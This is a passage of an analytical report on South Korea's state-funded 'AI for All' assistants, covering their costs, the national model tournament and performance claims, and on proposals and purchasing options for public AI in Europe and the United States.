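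The government intends its funding to be temporary. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wrote in July that the state would carry the early risk and withdraw once the market could sustain itself, according to 최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*. 윤 (2026), in *전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*, reported in June that the ministry planned to use public money until 2028 and was considering sharing the operating costs with companies. The programme as a whole runs until 2030.

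All three operators also have ties to American AI companies. SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, KT has a partnership with Microsoft, and Kakao put ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk in October 2025. If they can earn more by selling access to a foreign assistant than by running their own, they may lose interest in AI for All when the subsidies shrink.

### Eleven dollars per user

For 2026 the government is lending the three consortia 512 Nvidia B200 chips, mainly to develop the services. The 2027 budget pays for running the services. The government will spend about 170 billion won to rent some 2,000 B200s, divide 30 billion equally among the consortia, and spend 50 billion to help outside developers add agents. These figures come from a September briefing, reproduced in full in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service* (Han and Shin, 2026).

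Each consortium hopes to have about 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. If all three reach that number and keep it through 2027:

250 billion won ÷ 15 million users ≈ 16,700 won per user per year

15 million users ÷ 2,000 chips = 7,500 users per chip

The first figure is about $11. The same person may use two or three of the services, in which case the government would be reaching fewer people and spending more on each. The earlier serving-cost examples give an idea of what $11 buys.

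| Use | Cost per user per year |
|---|---|
| Five short answers a day at DeepSeek V3.2's prices | $3 |
| Five short answers a day at DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices | $19 |
| Five agent tasks a day at $1 per million tokens | $91 |
| AI for All's 2027 budget, with 15 million users | $11 |

The first two costs include the model's input text, before discounts for repeated text. The budget covers ordinary chat with a moderately priced model, but only about an eighth of the cost of heavy agent use.

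A calculation from the chips' speed gives a similar answer. A B200 can theoretically perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly twice as many as the chips DeepSeek used. If it reaches 10 percent of that speed and the model needs as much calculation per token as DeepSeek V3, the chip produces about 3,000 tokens a second, or 34,000 a day for each of its 7,500 users. If the busiest hour has three times the average traffic, only about 11,000 of those are usable, enough for some 23 short answers a day or one 50,000-token agent task every four or five days. Long web pages and documents would lower these numbers, but the many monthly users who don't use the assistant on a given day would raise them.

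The government can therefore afford to promise unlimited chat, at least to 15 million people, but not unlimited use of agents that work on people's problems all day. An agent that handles only public services is much cheaper to offer without limits, because few people need more than a handful of certificates a year. More demanding agents will probably be among the functions that companies can charge for.

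The promise covers everyone, however, and the budget would be only about $3 per person if all 51 million residents signed up. *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토"* (안, 2026) reports that KT is preparing its own systems for as many as 20 million users. The operators must also add their own money to match the government's support for chips, according to The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026).

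The rent is also high. Using one chip for a year costs 85 million won (about $57,000), almost as much as the $60,000 assumed earlier for buying a newer B300 with its share of a server. Rent usually includes electricity and the building, and the government can stop paying if hardly anyone uses the service. But buying some of the chips might be cheaper for a programme that is supposed to last until 2030.

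Renting Nvidia chips also fits poorly with the aim of depending less on foreign technology. Two South Korean chip companies, FuriosaAI and Rebellions, belong to the consortia, and KT expects to shift more of the work to domestic chips over time. FuriosaAI's chief executive said in September that Korean chips should produce a significant portion of the service's tokens, but nobody has set a quota.

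### A tournament for national models

The Korean models come largely from a separate state programme with a budget of about 530 billion won ($350 million), more than twice what AI for All gets for 2027. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It gives them chips and eliminates the weakest at each stage. The budget is fairly modest for several teams to share, since Z.ai alone spent $216 million on research compute in a year.

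The first round, in January 2026, eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and had been the most vocal advocate of "sovereign AI", or AI under a country's own control. But its model used an encoder and weights from Alibaba's Qwen, as 윤 describes, and the ministry ruled that the model was not independent. Teams could use open-source designs but had to train the weights themselves. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, supported the decision because a foreign developer could change its terms or start charging. That risk is a good reason to keep the ability to train models, but a weaker reason to reject weights already released under a permissive license.

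The start-up Motif Technologies then joined the programme and lost its place in the second round in August. The ministry eventually published all the scores, which *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists.

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
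| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif lost despite having the best test results. It received the worst ratings from both experts and users. Its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The ministry said this ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026). All four models scored above 31. A public assistant may well be better off with a model that people like using, but members of the general public awarded only 10 of the 100 points. AI professionals awarded the other 15 points in the user category.

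The losing teams can still take part in AI for All. Motif and NC AI both joined KT's consortium, and officials said in July that a model could meet the standard for independence even if its team had left the tournament. KT plans to use seven models, with Upstage's as the main one, and to send each request to a model that suits it. SK Telecom was testing a mix of about three models in September, including its own A.X K2. Kakao will mainly use its own Kanana models and LG's K-EXAONE.

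The remaining teams are building larger models. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, according to 안 and 서's *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (2026). Lim Woo-hyung of LG AI Research told them that small models alone could not close the gap with the big foreign companies. The government plans to choose two finalists at the end of 2026, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). The government is also considering a new project for frontier models, which suggests that officials don't expect the tournament alone to produce one.

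### Ninety percent of what?

On December 1, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that AI for All had reached 90 percent of the performance of foreign companies' paid services (송, 2026, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*). The next day, he described its quality as on par with global services (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*). Neither report names a test or a foreign product behind these claims.

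How close one model comes to another depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 94 percent of GPT-5.5's score on one test and 56 percent on another. A model that reaches 90 percent of another's score can also be much less reliable. If a paid service answers 95 percent of questions correctly and a Korean one gives 90 percent as many correct answers, the Korean one makes nearly three times as many mistakes.

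People closer to the products have been more cautious. Kim Se-woong, a vice president at Kakao, said in September that it would be difficult to surpass American companies' AI on performance for now, and that Kakao would concentrate on convenience instead. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, said in August that both the benchmark results and the public's ratings showed the Korean models were not yet ready to compete with foreign ones (김, 2026, *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*). Both men spoke months before the launch, so the services may have improved since.

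A closed beta test began on October 16 (유, 2026, *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*). At the beginning of December the testers were still people connected with the services, so nobody outside the project could check Bae's claim. The claim is probably too generous for difficult work, given Kakao's own assessment. It could be roughly true for everyday questions, where the best models have little room to do better.

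The ministry says that of about 23 million Koreans who used generative AI in 2025, 21 million relied on the free versions of foreign products. If the Korean services did come close to the paid versions, they would be better than what most users have now. Bae told the cabinet that another service at the level of the free versions would have no appeal.

### Winning through phones, messages and public records

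In April 2026 ChatGPT had 23.45 million users in South Korea, Gemini 8.45 million and Claude 2.41 million, according to The Next Web. Only 1.8 million Koreans paid for AI services, though those who did paid readily. 윤 cites Sensor Tower estimates that South Korea accounted for 5.4 percent of the ChatGPT app's worldwide revenue but only 1.5 percent of its downloads. AI for All therefore has to win over people who are mostly satisfied with free services, or reach those who don't use AI yet.

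The selection rules favored companies that already had an audience. In the presentation round, reach and plans for attracting users counted for 50 of the 100 points, quality, stability and security together for 30, and benefits to the domestic AI industry for 20. Firefox lost ground partly because its rivals came preinstalled on people's devices, and the ministry has tried to give its assistants a similar advantage.

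SK Telecom's service, A.dot All, lets people call or text a number without installing an app, which should help older people in particular. Kakao's Toktok Baksa works inside KakaoTalk, which nearly everyone in the country uses. KT's Ieum Cube will be available on televisions and through the web portal Daum, and will draw on partners' listings of products and apartments. KT's consortium counts more than 60 million users across its members' services, which is more than the country's population, so many people must be counted more than once.

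The operators' most distinctive advantage is access to government data and services. SK Telecom plans to connect its assistant to the state's online services so that it can issue 83 kinds of certificates, such as proof of residence. The company also wants the assistant to explain people's medical records in plain language and remind them of follow-up tests. Kakao's Kim said that if the government connected enough data and services in finance, health care and administration, the Korean assistants could do things that foreign ones could not.

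ChatGPT can explain how to apply for a benefit, but it can't submit the form unless the government gives it access. A public assistant with that access could therefore be more useful for certain jobs than a more capable rival. If the state reserved access for its chosen operators, residents who preferred another assistant couldn't use it for those jobs. Opening access to all operators would benefit residents more, but AI for All would lose much of what sets it apart.

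These connections will mostly arrive after the launch. The services will begin mainly as chatbots, and the operators will add specialized agents from 2027, including one for booking train tickets, according to 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*. In late November the ministry was still negotiating with other ministries over access to public data. Bae expects the services to be finished perhaps at the end of 2027. So Koreans will first use the chatbot, which is the part of AI for All most like ChatGPT and also its weakest part. Some may try it in December, find it worse than ChatGPT and not come back when the agents are ready.

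### Free, paid or rewarded

Two weeks before the launch, President Lee Jae-myung questioned whether the service should be free. He told the cabinet that charging would make people value it more, according to 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. The government may discuss returning at least the amount of the fee in local currency, which people can spend at shops in their area. The president also proposed a "data dividend" that would reward people for using the service heavily, because their use helps improve it. The next day, Bae still promised a free service.

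A fee that the government refunds would cost users nothing in the end, but it would put off the people the programme most wants to reach, because someone who has never used AI is unlikely to pay first and claim the money back later. With the dividend, the state would pay for the chips needed to serve heavy use and then pay the users as well. The dividend would also attract people who ask pointless questions for the reward, and their conversations would be poor training material.

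The president's other argument for a national service is control of data. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," he said, citing a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report. In practice, the three operators will store the data and be responsible for leaks. They may use conversations to improve their services if the user consents or if they remove personal details. Storing the data in South Korea puts it under Korean law but doesn't by itself make it safer. In 2025 hackers stole SIM card data on about 23 million SK Telecom customers, and an assistant with access to medical records would hold far more sensitive information.

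South Korean critics have also asked how the services will survive without subsidies. 김 points out that unlimited free use by 23 million people would increase computing and server costs, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to earn money from such assistants. Kim Dong-hwan thinks the services have to start free and that each operator must then find its own source of income, much as search engines eventually found advertising. If the operators also turn to advertising, South Korea could end up with Korean-owned, ad-funded assistants much like ChatGPT's free plan.

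In the sympathetic article *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, Haggard (2026) calls access to AI "the part a government can deliver by decision". Whether people gain from AI depends on how it affects their jobs and the decisions made about them, and Haggard argues that South Korea does not yet have the capacity to evaluate these effects. The draft 2027 budget raises the science ministry's AI spending by 84 percent to 9.4 trillion won, but only 15.2 billion of that, or 0.16 percent, is for AI safety technology. A Korean government research institute paid to distribute Haggard's article, so its criticism is more credible than its praise.

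### What usage in 2027 would show

By about March 2027 the ministry expects to know which services people use most, and it will probably give those operators more chips. The number of monthly users will be the easiest figure to publish but one of the least informative. The year-end target falls 16 days after the launch, when curiosity and advertising will be highest, and an operator could reach it by showing the assistant to people who already use its other products. If 15 million people used AI for All as rarely as Meta AI's users did in 2025, they would make 3 million requests a day, compared with at least 30 million if they used it as often as ChatGPT's users.

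Requests per user and the share of December's users still active in summer would be much better evidence that people like the services. Once the public can log in, independent tests could settle whether Bae's 90 percent was realistic.

If ChatGPT's Korean audience fell well below 23 million while AI for All grew, people would probably be switching, and a state-funded assistant would have taken users from the market leader for the first time. If both grew, AI for All would be reaching new people or serving as a second assistant. That would help with the digital divide but do little to reduce dependence on foreign companies. If people used the certificate and benefits functions heavily but the chatbot little, that would suggest the government should connect its services to any assistant people like, including foreign ones.

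A data dividend would make all these figures harder to interpret, because some people would use the services for the money. The government would have to check how many of them kept asking questions after the payments stopped.

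## Proposals for public AI, from a joint laboratory to buying from companies

South Korea pays companies to run assistants for its residents. Advocates of public AI want governments to go further and own the computers and models, alone or with other countries. Companies are selling their assistants to US government agencies at steep discounts, which makes public ownership harder to justify.

### The case for a public option

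A public option is a service that a government offers alongside private ones, like a public university. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) propose one for AI in the United States in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. The government would build data centers, train models in them, organize its own data for training and hire many more AI specialists. It would also regulate AI companies somewhat like utilities. A chip maker might have to stay out of cloud computing, for example, and a cloud provider would have to offer every customer the same terms.

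Sitaraman and Pascal argue that very few companies can afford the computers needed for advanced AI, and that companies with little competition abuse their position and innovate less. These companies also invest where they expect profits, so they have spent billions on choosing which videos and ads to show people and far less on improving veterans' benefits. A government that depends on them can lose a service because of one person's decision, as Ukraine's army did when Elon Musk withheld Starlink satellite coverage from a planned attack. A public model would give agencies a backup. Even if the public never used it, it could lower prices, because companies bidding for government contracts would know that the government could do the work itself.

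Another advantage, in their view, is that the government wouldn't have to pay for shareholders' profits. This would save little at the moment, since Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and its investors were in effect subsidizing its customers. The saving would grow if the leading companies later raised their prices.

In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) blame many of AI's harms on the business strategies behind it. They think a public developer could use licensed data and renewable energy, then provide the model at cost, like a utility. Their main example is Apertus, the Swiss universities' model. They estimate that its computing cost $36 million to $100 million, assuming $6 to $10 per chip-hour. That is several times the earlier estimate, which assumed $2 per chip-hour, but a small country could still afford it.

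They also argue that a weaker model can still be useful. In one analysis of people's votes, models that scored 20 percent higher on knowledge tests won only 67 percent of comparisons, so people might prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's about a third of the time. But people choose one assistant and use it for nearly everything, so someone who prefers GPT-5's answers two times out of three will probably open ChatGPT every time.

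Public ownership also doesn't guarantee public control. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that the Apertus team deliberately keeps its distance from Swiss political institutions. The team wrote the charter of values that it trained the model to follow, then surveyed about 140 residents, who mostly agreed with the charter. That is more consultation than most companies offer, but voters can't change it.

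### Would governments find the staff?

*A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) is a response to Sitaraman and Pascal by someone who works in AI infrastructure. Lockwood considers hiring the biggest obstacle. He says there is "no such thing" as affordable, mission-driven AI staff, and that even experts trained by the government would leave once they learned what companies pay.

Ai2's loss of staff to Microsoft supports his view. Apertus is evidence against it. Its co-lead Imanol Schlag estimated that about 20 research staff worked mainly on it for six months, with about 80 others contributing less. A government can apparently assemble enough people for a mid-sized model, at least where it already has strong universities. A frontier laboratory would need many more and would have to keep them for years.

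Lockwood also rejects the claim that AI companies face little competition. Since 2024, companies have kept undercutting each other to win government customers, which mostly supports his view. But a monopoly could still emerge, especially when five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

His most useful objection is that most of the spending on a public option would go toward duplicating data centers and models that companies already have, while better veterans' benefits would require a good application. He prefers the way the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have long built supercomputers, with public money and private contractors. A government could follow this advice and build only the application, but it would still depend on the model's supplier.

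### Three plans for a joint laboratory

Countries smaller than the United States and China could share the cost of the model. Tan, Jackson and colleagues, including the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, propose this in *Airbus for AI* (2025) for countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. They argue that separate national efforts, such as a $30 million model or a $500 million data center, are too small to seriously challenge the leaders, and that state-funded laboratories tend to produce research that few people use. National champions have trouble attracting users too. Le Chat, the French company Mistral's assistant, had less than 4 percent of the market in France in 2025, while ChatGPT had about 80 percent worldwide.

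One proposal is a Public AI Company. Each country would contribute a laboratory or a company, and the joint enterprise would handle pretraining, computing, branding and product strategy. National branches would adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centers, much as national airlines fly planes that Airbus builds. Governments could help by promising in advance to buy the service. To limit political interference, the enterprise would have no permanent national quotas and would be shut down under a prearranged plan if it failed to deliver.

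Ten people would start with three months and 100,000 GPU-hours, worth about $150,000 and equivalent to about 46 chips running continuously, to produce a first version from existing open models. Joshua Tan leads product work at the Public AI Inference Utility, which offers Apertus to the public and received more computing than that in donations for its launch month alone. So the first stage largely exists already, but it hasn't yet shown much public demand. The next stage is much harder, since Tan and colleagues put the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion, about 13,000 times the starting budget for computing.

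*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 plan from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes an institution that would be far larger from the start. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Program directors would fund outside teams, while in-house staff would work on security-sensitive research and on scaling up promising ideas. Representatives of the member countries would keep ultimate control, with advice from two boards of independent experts. Besides EU states, the first members could include Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

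The budget is €10–12 billion a year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so a lab with this budget would have been a serious competitor by that year's standards. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. A budget of this size can become too small while governments are still negotiating it.

A third version, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training, then each run the model as much as its people need. This is the best economic argument for a joint laboratory, because ten countries that train ten similar models pay for the same work ten times.

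| | Airbus for AI | CERN for AI | Mid-sized economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $150,000 of computing to start | €30–35 billion over three years | No total |
| Computing | Existing public machines | Its own, partly rented out | Existing supercomputers and planned data centers |
| Control | A company with national branches | Member countries, advised by two boards | A few central sites, with shared costs and benefits |
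| Timetable | First version in three months | Large budget from the first year | Soon, before training costs rise further |
| Main aim | Models and a service people buy | Trustworthy AI, eventually at the frontier | A frontier model that each country runs itself |

The OECD article is probably too optimistic about recruiting staff. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have moved to American companies, and a joint laboratory would have to persuade them to leave.

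### What Europe's computers could train

The plans rely heavily on public computers, and Europe has some large ones. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips and Switzerland's Alps nearly 11,000. The EU also plans five "gigafactories", data centers with more than 100,000 chips each, and the OECD article expects them by 2027. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, offers a way to compare these machines. By Epoch AI's estimate its training took 246 million hours on H100 chips, so the time another machine would need is:

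days = 246 million ÷ (number of chips × speed relative to an H100 × 24)

The chips in Jupiter and Alps are about as fast as an H100, and a gigafactory's chips are assumed to be twice as fast. Public supercomputers also have other users. Training Apertus used 38 percent of Alps at its peak, so the last column of the table shows the time with the same share of each machine.

| Machine | Chips | Whole machine | 38 percent of it |
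|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 10,752 | 2.6 years | 6.9 years |
| Jupiter | 24,000 | 14 months | 3.1 years |
| One planned gigafactory | 100,000 | 7 weeks | 4.4 months |

The times would nearly double if the chips ran only as efficiently as they did for Apertus. Europe's existing supercomputers could therefore train many models like Apertus, but a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the largest of them for a year or more. The EU's smaller "AI factories" don't change this. CFG notes that investment in each is capped at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, while OpenAI was building clusters with over 100,000.

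A gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training run fairly quickly, but the frontier has moved since 2025. If the compute for leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, a run in mid-2027 will take 25 times as much as Grok 4's. One gigafactory would need three and a half years for it, and all five together would need more than eight months. These estimates may be too high, since companies don't always make their next run bigger, but they leave out the compute for experiments before the run.

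Europe also has to pay for the gigafactories and finish them. At the $60,000 per chip assumed earlier, 500,000 chips would cost $30 billion, more than the roughly €20 billion the EU has committed to AI computing, according to the OECD article. Private investors would have to supply much of the rest and would want paying customers for the machines. The 2027 date looks optimistic because the EU had not chosen any sites by the end of 2025, which left at most two years for approval and construction.

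Combining machines in different countries would be another way to reach the necessary scale. The OECD article describes a French and British project on training methods that let each country keep its data at home. Such methods work, but Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model trained this way, used only about one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

### The records of Airbus and CERN

Airbus succeeded, but slowly. France and West Germany founded it in 1970, its first plane entered service in 1974, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Governments lent it much of the money for new planes and waited decades for it to catch up. Airlines keep a plane for 20 years or more, so a good design could keep selling in the meantime. An AI model can fall well behind within a year, so a laboratory that took three decades to catch up would be offering outdated models throughout that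 time.

Airbus also had customers who wanted an alternative to American suppliers and were used to paying for planes. A public assistant would have to attract people who can use ChatGPT for free. Coyle seems aware of this problem, and in *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* suggests that early demand come from European industry, through an EU initiative for high-value industrial uses. Companies with confidential designs probably have more reason to pay for a European model than someone who wants help with an email.

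Dividing the work is another difficulty. Airbus could make wings in Britain and fuselages in Germany, but the steps of a training run depend on one another too closely for each country to take a separate part. Even Airbus had trouble in 2006, when wiring from Hamburg didn't fit the A380s it was assembling in Toulouse, partly because the sites used different versions of their design software. The mistake helped delay the plane by about two years. For similar reasons, Tan and colleagues want the Public AI Company to offer "one API, not twenty" and to start with at most four laboratories.

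CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better precedent for research than for an assistant. Twelve countries founded it in 1954. Its annual budget is roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs, about an eighth of what CERN for AI would need. CERN approved its largest particle collider in 1994 and recorded the collider's first collisions in 2009. Physicists could wait because no company was about to build a better one. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, and CERN gave the software away in 1993, but other organizations made the browsers that brought the web to the public.

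### Europe's Frontier AI Initiative

France, Germany and the European Commission have adopted part of the idea. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes their plan for a nonprofit laboratory, scheduled to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The founders promised "the best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world". That could still mean a modest budget. Ai2's largest project for open models has $152 million over five years, and Current AI's funders have committed a little over $400 million. The laboratory could outspend both and still have far too little money to train a frontier model.

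The initiative aims to develop models that are more reliable as well as more capable, with help from other countries, investors and charities. CFG likes the nonprofit structure because researchers would feel less pressure to release products. But the founders intend to hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over". If one of those projects became a popular assistant, it might pass from a nonprofit to investors as OpenAI did, though in this case the founders would have planned the move from the start.

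Experts disagree about whether middle powers should attempt this. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they can't match the United States or China in every part of AI and shouldn't try to be self-sufficient. Leicht used to doubt that countries needed their own frontier AI, but in *The Moonshot* he argues that America has become too unpredictable to rely on, so a sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre".

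Whether a country needs a frontier model depends on what it wants the AI for. Leicht's argument is strongest for cyberdefense, where being six months behind could be dangerous. An assistant that explains tax forms doesn't need a frontier model, and a country could run it on an open-weight model that nobody abroad can switch off.

### Shared computing for researchers

The United States has tried a more modest form of public AI, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and training. Sitaraman and Pascal reported in September 2024 that it was still a small pilot and depended on computing donated by companies, including the dominant AI companies. They considered it a step in the right direction but not truly public.

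A government task force had proposed a much larger version in January 2023, costing $2.6 billion over six years. The whole budget would pay for about five final training runs at Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million each. Allowing for experiments, it would more realistically pay for about one frontier model. Both the proposal and the training cost are now dated, and if costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, the budget would no longer cover even one final run.

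But NAIRR was never meant for that purpose. It divides its computing among many projects, which helps a university test an idea but can't produce a national assistant. A proposed Department of Energy program called FASST, which would use the department's supercomputers and scientific data for AI, had a similar limit. The president's budget requested $455 million for it, slightly less than the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

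### Buying, building and the options between

Most governments have cheaper ways to get an assistant. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, including people involved in SEA-LION and Apertus, describes two ways to buy, two ways to build and three ways to combine the two.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buy tokens from a company's service | Fast, with almost no hardware | Data leaves government networks |
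| Buy a private copy of a company's model | More privacy and a stable version | Expensive if few people use it |
| Connect a bought model to the government's own files | Strong model, local information | The supplier still controls the model |
| License a company's base model and post-train it | Avoids the risk of pretraining | Depends on the company's license |
| Run a service jointly with a company on local servers | Data and hardware stay in the country | The company still supplies the model |
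| Adapt an open-weight model | Control over the adapted weights | Original training data is often secret |
| Train a model from scratch | The most control | Very high demands on money, staff and computing |

SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, connected a bought model to its private files. It uses the model to analyze 30,000 customer cases every quarter and keeps the records in its own database. Lu and colleagues report that this made the work 62.5 times faster. France and Germany are trying a joint service for public administration that uses models from Mistral, business software from SAP and European data centers.

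The framework uses seven criteria to compare the options:

- sovereignty
- privacy, safety and security
- cost
- effects on the economy and regions
- whether the country has the necessary resources and can sustain the project
- fit with national languages and culture
- how costs and capabilities are changing

For a general assistant, these criteria conflict. Cost and available staff favor buying or adapting a model, while sovereignty favors having one that no supplier can withdraw. Language could favor either, depending on how well existing models handle it. The last criterion is a reason to delay expensive projects, since a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, but a government that keeps delaying may never acquire the skills to build one. Lu and colleagues suggest buying first while investing in people and computers. They also advise using several suppliers and leave each government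 to decide which criteria matter most.

### From one dollar to half price

The American government's experience shows how attractive buying can be. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that they could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Competitors followed quickly. 정 (2026) reports a similar offer from Anthropic, prices of 42 to 47 cents from Google and xAI, and a free year of Microsoft's Copilot.

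The $1 deal ended in September 2026. Its replacement runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI waives its usual license fee of $15 per user per month and charges half price for usage, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. State, local and tribal governments can also join, raising the number of people who could get access from just over 1 million to about 23 million. The offer has no minimum order, and OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* says each agency pays for its own use.

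California announced an agreement with OpenAI on December 4, 2026, with no license fee and half-price usage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that it came months after a similar deal for Claude.

So agencies get the software for free but pay to use it. Laura Stanton, a GSA official, said in the agency's announcement that the first deals let agencies try AI before committing to a long purchase, and that paying by use was the next step now that AI was becoming part of their regular work. This is a reasonable way to buy unfamiliar technology, and it is also how companies usually sell a product with an introductory offer.

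Suppose an agency has 1,000 users and spends $100,000 a year on half-price usage. If the discount ended, the same usage would cost $200,000 and the licenses another $180,000, raising the bill to $380,000. OpenAI may well extend the discount, especially if Google and Anthropic are still competing for the same customers.

GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for some 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion, or about $400 per employee. The savings figure presumably compares the deals with normal prices. Agencies might never have bought so many accounts at those prices, so the actual saving is probably smaller.

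These discounts weaken the case for a public model in the short term. A finance minister who can get one of the strongest assistants for half price will find it hard to defend spending billions on a weaker one. The discounts could hurt a joint laboratory even more, because Tan and colleagues count on governments as early customers. Agencies that already use ChatGPT have less reason to commit to buying a model that doesn't exist yet.

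However, the offers cover government employees and don't directly help residents who want an assistant without ads or one that works well in a language with few speakers. Foreign governments may not get the same terms.

### A government website with a company's AI

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, an AI chatbot for questions about federal services. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources and that Google is a technology partner. People can type or speak questions about benefits, fees and deadlines, or upload a PDF. The site only gives information for now, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027.

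America.gov is much narrower than South Korea's AI for All, which includes general chatbots. It is closer to the public-service agent that each Korean operator must provide, and it could also benefit from a direct connection to government services. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that President Trump signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

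This is close to what Lockwood recommends. The government designed the website and controls the official information, and a company helps with the technology. As in South Korea, residents would have more choice if other assistants could use the same connections. If America.gov were the only assistant that could use them, the company would gain experience with government services that its rivals would lack.

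### Depending on a supplier

Sitaraman and Pascal worry that a company could withhold a critical service over a political disagreement. Lockwood doubts that a successful company would do this, because the damage to its business would outlast any president. Price rises and unwanted changes, such as Google's removal of two Gemini models from free accounts, seem more likely than a sudden refusal of service. A government has a contract and more bargaining power than Gemini's free users did, but it can't keep a closed model running after the supplier retires it.

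Dependence also grows through ordinary use. Staff learn how one assistant works, programmers connect it to the agency's databases, and managers redesign jobs around it. Eventually, switching costs more than accepting a moderate price rise. The agency may also lose the people who could judge whether a rival product is better. Sitaraman and Pascal are right that governments need their own experts even when they buy from companies, though a small team that tests products costs far less than a laboratory that trains models.

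Foreign governments run a greater risk, because an American law or sanctions order could cut off a service even if the company wanted to continue it. They could reduce the risk by keeping an open-weight model ready on their own machines. The model would be weaker than the service they had lost, but it could handle much of the routine writing and translation.

OpenAI's agreement with American governments ends on December 31, 2028. An agency that has kept its test questions, records and connecting software independent of ChatGPT could then invite Google, Anthropic or a nonprofit to bid for the work. An agency that has built everything around ChatGPT would have to redo much of it or pay whatever OpenAI charges.
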